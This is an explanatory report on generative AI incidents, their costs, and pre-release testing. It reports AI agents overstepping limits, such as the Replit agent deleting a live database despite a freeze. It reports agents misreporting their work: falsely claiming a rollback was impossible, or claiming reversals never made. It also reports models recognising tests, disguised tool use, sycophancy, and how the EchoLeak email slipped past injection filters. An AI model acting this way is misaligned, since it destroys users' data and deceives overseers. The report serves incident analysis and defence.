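The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that one specially written email could have made Copilot pass private data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. The attack got past a Microsoft classifier for detecting prompt injection and a control that removed links. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and said nobody had exploited it. EchoLeak was therefore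 a hazard rather than an incident. The fix did not end the problem, since Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* three more attacks of this general kind, collectively named ReLeak.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to trick an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 into revealing a secret file by emailing it. None of the more than 6,000 emails succeeded. If they were a fair sample of attacks, the success rate would probably be below about one in 2,000.

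The emailed attacks may not have been a fair sample. After about 500 emails, the assistant wrote in its notes that the messages were likely a security exercise. For a time, the software also processed emails in batches, so obvious attacks made the model more likely to treat the emails that followed as attacks. The assistant had also been told not to reply to emails, which made attacks harder. A real attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Removing one of Willison's three conditions, for example by giving the assistant no way to send anything out, protects a company even when an attack fools the model.

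### Two deleted databases

When a product has tools, meaning functions that let the model run commands or change files, a mistake takes effect as soon as the software carries out the command. A customer who reads a wrong answer from a chatbot may have time to check it before acting. The company can also publish a correction to a wrong answer, but it can restore a deleted database only if a copy survives.

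In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a software agent from Replit, whose tools let people build programs by describing what they want. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his approval. The agent was working in a development environment but could also change the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

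The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all, and The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. The false answer delayed the recovery, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model generates its account of an error in the same way as any other answer.

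In the DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026, an agent again destroyed data its user wanted to keep, but this time it announced the command first and the user let it run. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site's online data courses, describes what happened in the AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers. Grigorev had left the file where Terraform lists what it manages on his old computer, so Terraform started building duplicates of everything.

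He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform files over so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current list with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed deleting everything on the list with a single Terraform command, saying this would be cleaner than removing items one by one. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and didn't stop it.

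The agent had permission to run Terraform commands on the live system, so the command removed the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work. It also deleted the automatic backups. Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon, whose staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

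Grigorev blamed himself. The agent had advised him to keep the two websites separate, and he had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Backups don't always restore everything an agent deletes. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a database after mistaking a live system for a test one, and backups recovered only part of the data, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly erased a TV show's finished season, leaving the show unable to air (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

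### 547 failures of coding assistants

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) contains the largest collection of such cases. It started with 16,586 issues, which are public complaints and requests, from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789 candidates. Three people read these and discarded setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, which left 547 confirmed failures. All of them arose while people were trying to do normal work, and none depended on a malicious user.

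The researchers graded each failure on a five-point scale. They rated 176 as high, meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of work, and 150 as critical, meaning immediate and irreversible. Together these make up nearly 60% of the total. A single failure could have several consequences:

| Consequence | Failures | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or broken systems | 411 | 75.1% |
| Data loss | 170 | 31.1% |
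| Security breach | 101 | 18.5% |
| Financial loss | 48 | 8.8% |

The most common failure was breaking an explicit instruction or limit (221 cases), followed by destructive operations (134) and bypassing access controls (100). In 86 cases the agent claimed to have done something, such as reversing a change, without evidence that it had. Such claims make other failures worse because the user stops looking for the damage.

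Some failures went unnoticed for months. One developer asked an agent for cloud infrastructure for a small dataset, and the agent chose an expensive database without warning about the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a system that should have cost about $30.

The study found that 547 of 16,586 GitHub issues, or 3.3%, described a safety failure, but it does not give the share of tasks that went wrong. People don't open issues to report tasks that went well. If the 547 failures came from ten million tasks, the recorded rate would be about one in 18,000, and if they came from a hundred million, about one in 180,000. The true rate would be higher in either case, because many users never complain in public and companies often deal with failures internally.

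The severity figures have a similar problem, because someone who loses three weeks of work is more likely to complain than someone whose agent renamed a file. Severe failures therefore probably make up less than 60% of all failures. Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent severe, visible failures.

The study also found that bug fixing and setup accounted for more than 65% of the failures, and concluded that giving agents the power to change things raises the risk. That is plausible, but these tasks may account for more failures because people use agents for them more often. The complaints run only to early January 2026 and often omit the model's version, so the study can't show how newer models compare.

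### Limits that don't depend on the model

Lemkin's freeze could have worked only if the agent had followed it. A database that refuses the command would have been safe either way.

The simplest limit is to give the agent fewer permissions. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compared broad and narrower permissions on several data systems. The narrower ones mostly blocked commands that erase a whole collection at once. The table shows how often original records were lost.

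| System | Broad permissions | Narrower permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| OpenSearch | 3.2% | 3.0% |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty the whole store, and the narrower permissions blocked those commands. The zero for Kafka is partly luck, since two of its 14 original losses came from a command that the narrower permissions still allowed. On the other four systems, most losses came from ordinary commands that both sets of permissions allowed. A deployer therefore has to know which commands cause the damage, and the agent will need some of those commands for its work.

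The test also couldn't show whether the restrictions made agents complete fewer ordinary tasks on Valkey and Kafka, where the restrictions helped most. Even with broad permissions, agents completed so few of these tasks that any further drop would have been hard to detect.

A separate test system protects live data from mistakes made during development. After Lemkin's case, Replit began automatically separating test and live databases, though it has not published measurements of the effect. Separation works only if the agent's password for the test system doesn't also open the live one. The agent in Antipov's report could confuse the two systems only because it had access to both.

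Backups reduce the harm after a mistake, provided that the agent can't delete them too. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared with the database, so he added copies that Terraform doesn't control. He also set up a nightly test that restores the latest backup and checks that it can be read. He turned on deletion protection as well, but this is a weaker limit if the agent is allowed to run the command that switches it off.

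*Parallax* (2026) proposes automatically saving a copy before every destructive action. This works for files and databases but cannot undo effects outside the system, such as an email the recipient has already read. *Parallax* recommends that a person approve actions with such effects first.

Approval is useful only if the software asks for it at the right moments. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 tools into five levels by how easily a person could reverse their effects, and wrote software that stops for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs of agents. It stopped the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. A simpler rule, based only on whether a tool reads or changes data, stopped 18. The better result required only nine extra requests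 for approval in 1,209 harmless runs.

With only 29 attacks, the true success rate could be as low as about 90%. The classification of tools is also unsettled, since the labels supplied with the tools differed from the researchers' draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. Because the runs were recordings, the test shows only that the software would have asked a person for approval. The person might have given it, since people sometimes approve such requests without reading them.

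## What do incidents cost, and who pays?

Few generative AI incidents have a known cost, and most of the known costs are small, from a few hundred dollars to about $100,000. Press figures in the millions and billions come from executives' estimates or share prices, neither of which measures the cost of incidents well. Companies pay nothing for much of the harm because the people who suffer it have no practical way to claim compensation.

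### What a company may have to pay

After an incident, a company may have to refund or compensate customers, pay court sanctions or settlements, and repair the product or take it out of service. It may also lose customers, and its share price may fall.

Compensation and sanctions are the easiest to find, because courts and journalists record them. The table lists sums from cases in earlier sections.

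| Case | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's false promise of a refund | C$650.88 | Awarded; the customer had claimed C$880.36 |
| Costly database chosen by a coding agent | $2,400, where about $30 was expected | Billed |
| Two Delaware lawyers' citation errors | $3,000 | Ordered |
| Cleveland lawyer's four invented cases | $7,500 | Ordered; nothing paid by March 2026 |
| New York lawyer's false citations | Nearly $39,000 | Ordered |
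| Largest sum in the US data on false citations | $110,204 | Ordered |
| Deloitte Australia's invented references | Last instalment of a fee of about A$440,000 | Refund promised |
| Families' suits against Character.AI and Google | Undisclosed | Settled in principle |
| Families' suits against OpenAI | None decided | Claimed |

The table probably leaves out the largest payments, since companies have the most reason to keep those confidential. It also includes no class action that won money for its members, and those can cost companies far more. Meta, for example, agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy class action over Facebook's face recognition, which is not generative AI.

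Repair costs are harder to find. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, notes that news-based records don't include every fix that firms make privately. Most of the expense is staff time, which a company may never add up. The course operator whose agent deleted his database was billed for faster support from Amazon, but that bill didn't include his own time.

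Evidence about lost customers is even scarcer. Some Cursor customers said they were cancelling over the support bot's invented policy, while X announced record engagement during the Grok episode. Research on data breaches gives a rough idea of what can happen when customers do care. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which, after a breach, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales.

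A fall in the share price reflects investors' estimate of what the fines, repairs and lost customers will cost the company, so adding it to those costs would count the same money twice.

A company's costs also differ from the total harm. Air Canada's customer had already lost his money when the tribunal ruled, so the award only moved that loss to the airline. But the days an engineer spends rebuilding a deleted database add to the total harm, whoever pays for them.

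### The EY survey

The most quoted estimate of what AI failures cost companies comes from the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025), which ran an anonymous online survey of 975 senior executives in 21 countries in the summer of 2025. All had some responsibility for AI and worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Financial losses from "AI-related risks" were reported by 99% of them, and 64% reported losses above $1 million. EY put the average loss, "conservatively", at $4.4 million.

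EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, the full account of the survey, also gives a total of $4.3 billion. This is roughly the number of respondents multiplied by the average loss (975 × $4.4 million = $4.29 billion), so it is not a separate finding and does not cover companies outside the sample. Sterling's Reuters report, *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows*, gives the total as $4.4 billion.

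The main difficulty is what EY counted as an AI-related risk. The most common were breaking AI regulations (57%), harm to the company's sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* reports that executives in the British part of the survey also often named poor training data and high energy use. A company that missed a climate target because its AI used too much electricity could therefore report a loss, even if the AI worked perfectly and no customer complained. Executives less often reported the legal and reputational damage one would expect after an incident that harmed somebody. The questions also covered all AI, not just generative products.

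EY encourages a broader reading by also attributing these losses to "AI-related incidents". But the survey doesn't show that 99% of large companies have had an incident in the sense used here.

The losses are also the executives' own estimates. A company can look up what it paid in fines, but it has to guess what would have happened otherwise to estimate the cost of a biased output or a missed target. EY's results give some reason to doubt those guesses. When it asked the same executives to match five AI risks with the right controls, only 12% got all five right, and chief risk officers did slightly worse than average. The survey's anonymity helps, because it removes one reason to hide losses.

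Even at face value, the average loss is modest for companies of this size. A loss of $4.4 million is 0.44% of annual revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and a smaller share for all the others. An average can also hide large differences between losses. Celeny and colleagues cite a study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents in which the mean cost was $6 million but the median was only $170,000, because a few very large losses made up most of the total. The losses in EY's survey can't be as skewed, since 64% of respondents reported losing more than $1 million.

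EY has a commercial interest in the survey's results because it sells advice on managing AI. In June 2025, shortly before the survey, it also launched a set of AI tools for risk management. This doesn't make the figures false, but EY chose what to count as a loss, and a broad definition produces higher figures, which help EY sell its services.

AI incidents can be roughly compared with what companies tell their investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents with the official filings of the listed companies involved. US law requires these filings to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

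This is consistent with EY, because most companies with billions in revenue would have no duty to mention a loss of $4.4 million. But it suggests that a single incident rarely costs a large company enough to matter to its investors, unless companies are leaving out losses they should disclose. Allmendinger and colleagues can't rule that out, because they studied what companies disclosed, not what they paid.

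### How an event study works

Researchers who want a figure that doesn't depend on executives often turn to share prices. If investors learn of an incident on a Tuesday, the change in the company's value on that day should reflect what they expect the incident to cost. But the price would have moved a little anyway, so an event study tries to remove the ordinary movement:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

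The expected return is based on how the share has moved with the market in the past. Suppose a company's shares have typically moved 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of the news, the expected return is −1.2%. If the shares actually fall 3%, the abnormal return is −1.8%. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a loss of $900 million.

Celeny and colleagues also adjust the expected return for how shares in small companies, and shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value, are performing at the time. They add up the abnormal returns for the day before the news, the day of the news and the day after, because news can leak early or investors can take time to react.

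The method measures the combined effect of everything investors learned about the company in those days, so it can't isolate the effect of any one piece of news.

### Alphabet's $100 billion day

On 8 February 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value after its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Bard suggested that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a European telescope did so in 2004. People often attribute the loss to this mistake.

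Coulter and Bensinger's Reuters report from that day, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, describes several other reasons to sell. Google's presentation that morning failed to impress and didn't explain how or when Bard would be added to its search engine. The day before, Microsoft had announced that a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology was already publicly available. An analyst quoted in the report thought Google had "fallen asleep" on bringing AI into search. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% as Alphabet's fell by as much as 9%.

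Investors therefore had reason to think that Google could lose part of its main business to a competitor. The wrong answer may have made this more believable, but the threat would have existed even if Bard had answered correctly. Reuters reported the error shortly before the presentation began, so investors learned of both on the same trading day, and a daily return can't separate their effects. The best-known cost figure in this field comes from an incident that embarrassed Google but is not known to have harmed anyone who believed the advertisement.

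Microsoft's rise also makes Alphabet's abnormal return harder to calculate. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, warns that news about one company can move its rivals' shares and so distort the index that an event study uses as a benchmark. Suppose Microsoft made up a fifth of a technology index. Its 3% rise would add 0.6 percentage points to the index, and if Alphabet normally moved in line with that index, the study would overstate Alphabet's loss by the same 0.6 points.

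### Averages over many incidents

Researchers can reduce the effect of unrelated news by averaging over many events. This news will push the price down in some cases and up in others, so with enough events most of the effect should cancel out.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, studied five US companies and found an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. Five companies are too few for a reliable average, because one whose shares were collapsing for some other reason could account for more than half of the combined loss of about 105 percentage points.

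The uncertainty would be large even without such a case. A standard deviation of 25 percentage points among the five results is plausible if some of the falls were large and others small, and it would give a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 52% to a gain of about 10%. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. The incidents could have caused this, but companies already in trouble may also be more likely to have incidents and to see their shares fall.

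The rest of the financial industry lost an estimated 0.13% over three days, which is small enough to be ordinary market movement.

In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) used a much larger sample of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. They also found that share prices fell, and that small firms lost proportionally more than large ones. Accuracy failures led to the largest falls, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This order makes sense if investors care most about whether the product works, but it doesn't rank the failures by how badly they hurt people.

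An average over more than a hundred events can still mislead, as research on cyberattacks shows. Celeny and colleagues examined 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American companies. In the 126 incidents they could analyse most thoroughly, shares fell an average of 0.78% more than expected over three days, in line with earlier studies. The usual test of whether such a result could be chance is the t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Here it was −2.43, and a value further from zero than about 2 normally counts as significant.

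That calculation makes the standard error too small, for two reasons. Share prices swing more than usual around an incident, so chance alone can produce a larger average. Share prices also tend to move together across companies, so 126 incidents contain less information than 126 unrelated observations would. After Celeny and colleagues corrected for both, the t-statistic shrank to −1.03, which is well within the range that chance alone could produce.

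The correction did not change the average loss. The corrected result is compatible with a range from roughly a 2.3% loss to a 0.7% gain, so it doesn't rule out a loss to shareholders. The uncorrected estimate of the total loss was $277 billion of market value over about a decade, but the evidence can't show that the true figure is different from zero.

Data breaches were the exception, with a significant loss of between 1.2% and 1.3%. Celeny and colleagues tested ten types of incident, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that looks significant at the 5% level by luck. But an earlier study also found that shares fell mainly after breaches of confidential data, which makes this result more credible. If the pattern carries over to generative AI, a product that leaks customers' files could cost its owner more than one that swears at them. The average loss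 from a breach was $1.9 billion and the median was $105 million, so here too a few cases at very large companies dominate the average.

### Victims who cannot claim

When a company pays nothing for an incident, the victim usually bears the loss. Allmendinger and colleagues offer indirect evidence of how often this happens by checking whether each company warned investors about the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies did so for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable news.

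Their explanation is that companies disclose a risk when somebody can make them pay for it. Disinformation harms the public at large, so there is rarely one person who can sue. The wording of the filings supports this. Of the disclosed incidents involving safety failures or other limits of an AI system, 64% matched passages that named only the company as a victim, for example through lawsuits or lost revenue.

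Fraud victims are easy to identify, but companies had not disclosed this type of risk in 42% of fraud cases. Someone who loses their savings to a deepfake advertisement on Facebook has a good claim against the scammer but will probably never find them. US law largely protects the platform from liability for what others post. Nobody may know which product made the video, so the victim may have no developer to sue either. Deliberate misuse is the most common cause of generative AI incidents in the public record, and losses from it are among the hardest to recover.

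Other victims have a good claim that is too small to be worth pursuing. Air Canada's customer had access to an inexpensive online tribunal, but few people would hire a lawyer over C$650. A company could give thousands of customers the same wrong answer and compensate only the few who persist.

Regulators can fine a company even when its victims can't make it pay. The EU can fine a very large online platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and its AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses of AI. The money goes to public authorities, not to the people harmed.

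### Deployers and developers

If a victim does have a claim, it will often be against the deployer, because that is the company they dealt with. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) summarises a report by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, which counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. The report concluded that companies using other firms' AI tools carry most of the risk. Gallagher Re earns money from insurance, so it benefits when companies feel exposed, but its conclusion fits the rulings on false statements.

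Whether a deployer can pass the cost on to the developer depends on their contract. Suppose a fault in the model causes the electricity supplier's chatbot to misstate exit fees, and the supplier has to refund customers $2 million. If the supplier pays the developer $50,000 a year and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, the supplier can recover at most $50,000 and must bear at least $1.95 million itself. A contract may also include an indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to cover certain claims against its customers. The developer then pays for those claims even though the victim sued the deployer.

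Deployers seem less likely than providers to warn investors about these risks. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, but before 24% of those where they only deployed it. Deployers may be relying on general warnings about faulty products. They may also know less about the risk, since a provider can change its model without telling them.

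### Insurers

Insurers have begun to exclude generative AI, so a company's insurance may not cover such a claim. Most US businesses carry commercial general liability insurance, which pays if the business injures someone, damages their property, or causes "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Older policies usually didn't mention AI, so the insurer and the customer had to argue after a claim about whether the policy covered it.

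In January 2026 three standard exclusions became available. Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes the standard wording that many US insurers use, described them in Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*:

| Form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
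| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The broadest form, CG 40 47, could exclude several kinds of claim described earlier. If a chatbot falsely calls a business a fraud, the claim is for defamation, which CG 40 48 could also exclude. If a family sues over a suicide, the claim is for bodily injury, which CG 40 47 could exclude. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, gives the less obvious example of an employer that uses AI to investigate workplace accidents. The AI's output contributes to another injury, and the insurer refuses to pay because the loss arose from generative AI.

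The exclusions would make no difference to a case like Air Canada's. General liability insurance would not normally have covered the claim, because the customer lost money but suffered no injury, property damage or defamation.

By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all applied to state regulators to use these forms or their own equivalents, according to Rosanes. By mid-2026, a review of state filings found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states. These are regulatory records, not policies. One record can allow an insurer to add an exclusion to thousands of policies, or the insurer may never use it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Jergler, expected that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

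Other common policies also have gaps. According to *Gallagher Re*, a summary of the broker's report on the insurance site Captive.com, cyber insurance may pay when criminals use AI to attack a company, but generally not when the company's own AI defames someone or invents a fact. Insurance for professional mistakes in technology covers companies that provide technology services, so it is of limited use to an airline or law firm that only deploys a chatbot.

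Some specialist insurers now advertise cover for hallucinations or for models that perform worse than promised. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, describes the coverage as fragmented, so a company may need several policies and still find that none applies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer with state-approved terms) was available to replace the excluded cover.

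An insurance exclusion can also hurt the victim. A large technology company can pay a judgment from its own funds, but a small business without cover may go bankrupt before paying in full, leaving the injured person with only part of the award or nothing.

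## Does review before release prevent incidents?

Review before release can catch common faults that reviewers thought to look for. It can't rule out rare ones, and it often misses harm that depends on how people use the product. Even when review finds a fault, managers may release the product anyway. Nobody has measured how many incidents review prevents, largely because prevented incidents leave no public record.

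### The steps of a review

Suppose the electricity supplier is preparing to launch its chatbot. Its staff start by listing what could go wrong, and they probably won't test for a harm they haven't listed. Microsoft's *Types of AI harm* gives its own product teams six headings for such a list. Four cover output that is inaccurate, incomplete, biased or unsafe. The other two are failure to tell users that AI is involved and overreliance, which means that users accept answers without checking them. Listing harms can also expose a fault in the plan itself, such as a chatbot that quotes exit fees without linking to the tariff sheet.

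The staff then turn each harm into tests, for example a few hundred questions about exit fees with known answers. These find common errors that recur whenever someone asks a similar question. The tests should cover the whole product, including the system prompt and the document search, because many faults arise outside the model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes fluent answers that violate a company's business rules, calls to tools that don't exist, and updates that break something that used to work. A supplier that tested only the model would miss most of these failures.

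Red teaming finds faults that an ordinary question wouldn't trigger. A tester might hide an instruction in an email, or spend an afternoon talking the chatbot into promising a refund. Oregon alleges in its lawsuit that Grok's makers did too little red teaming before release.

The supplier also needs a pass mark. Microsoft, for example, automatically fails any design that scores 0 or 1 for preventing overreliance, whatever its overall score.

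A pass mark means little unless the scoring method is also fixed. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open models on five safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with their own scoring methods. They scored every set of answers with all five methods. On one set of prompts, 97% of the answers were unsafe by the benchmark's own method, but 12% were unsafe by a method that counts only specific harmful details. The other three methods gave 29%, 35% and 45%.

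The 97% figure comes from a method that treats almost any answer as unsafe, but the figures from the other four methods still differ almost fourfold. If a model could give at most 20% unsafe answers and still pass, the average model would pass under one method and fail under the other four. The safest and least safe models stayed near the ends of the ranking across methods, while models in the middle moved much more.

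People also disagree about what is unsafe. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described how hard it is to get human raters to agree.

Someone must then have the authority to stop the release, or faults that testers have found can still reach customers.

Finally, the supplier can release the chatbot to a small group of customers. These customers will ask things that the staff didn't think of, so the trial can reveal a missing tariff or a confusing phrase. The trial is a poor way to find faults that customers enjoy or can't recognise, such as a plausible but wrong fee.

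### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the chatbot passes 3,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would have a 99.9% chance of passing each test, and the chance of passing all of them would be:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05

If a product passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be 1,000 failures a day. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but these tests can't establish that. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a company would need about three million tests without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million.

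Kaur (2026) uses similar reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to defend testing against critics who call it worthless. If a harm occurs in 1% of answers, 299 tests have a 95% chance of revealing it, so a clean result is good evidence that the harm occurs in fewer than 1% of answers.

The same tests are nearly useless for rarer harms. A product that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in one well-known benchmark, and a product that fails half as often has a 77% chance. If the two failure rates seemed equally likely before the test, there is still a 44% chance that the higher one is correct after the product passes.

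Skilled red teaming can be far more efficient than running prompts and counting harmful answers. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red team would break 90% of unsafe products but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a product, that result is about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. The result provides no evidence if the team breaks safe products just as often as unsafe ones.

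These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. 3,000 rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Deliberately difficult prompts can make a product look worse than it is, while leaving a common situation out of the tests can make it look better.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that the same failure rate can mean different amounts of harm, depending on how often a situation arises. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of tests about self-harm and 1% about contracts. If a million daily conversations include 1,500 about self-harm and 50,000 about contracts, it would fail about 15 times a day on self-harm and 500 times on contracts. A company would still need to weight those counts by how badly each failure could hurt someone.

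### Do test results predict behaviour in use?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the difference between test results and real-world performance an "evaluation gap". OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap most directly. It compares predictions for the company's GPT-5 models with how the models behaved after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

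The researchers based one set of predictions on OpenAI's standard "Challenging Prompts" tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For the other set, they took ordinary past conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for faults such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use, and later checked real conversations for the same faults.

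When a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the standard tests had correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the replays had done so 92% of the time. Both percentages are consistent with a sample of only 13 cases, so they may be imprecise. The standard tests are still useful because they show how a model responds to difficult requests that a random sample of conversations may not contain.

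The replays underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction, mainly because the test set-up differed from the real product. Overall, the replays did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that each fault would be as common as in the previous model, partly because many of the rates had barely changed. They were more useful for faults whose rates did change.

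Even realistic tests can miss very rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

Standard tests may predict badly partly because models can recognise them, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of conversations from several standard tests and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. The replays looked much more like real use.

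The study measures faults that OpenAI's graders found in OpenAI's products. Most of those faults would not have injured anyone, so the results can't show how well either method predicts incidents.

Many tests also leave out the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain were given medical scenarios and asked to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the models were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was less often than the control group.

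The transcripts help explain the difference. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often didn't include it in their final answer.

Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor trials with simulated patients predicted these results well. The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But a company can find out whether they are only by testing with real people, because simulated users, like those in the Singapore test of companion chatbots, may not make the same mistakes.

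### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI completed most steps of a review before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

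The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. It also did well in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

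The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for about three days before the first fix and five before the withdrawal was complete.

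*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning than OpenAI's account does. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate users, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts say that staff had doubts and that the results of the user trial outweighed them.

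OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy because none of them measured it. A new test could fix that, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But the testers had noticed that something was wrong, and OpenAI overruled their warning. A new test would not have given them the power to stop the release. OpenAI already tested for hallucination and deception, and it used those results mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

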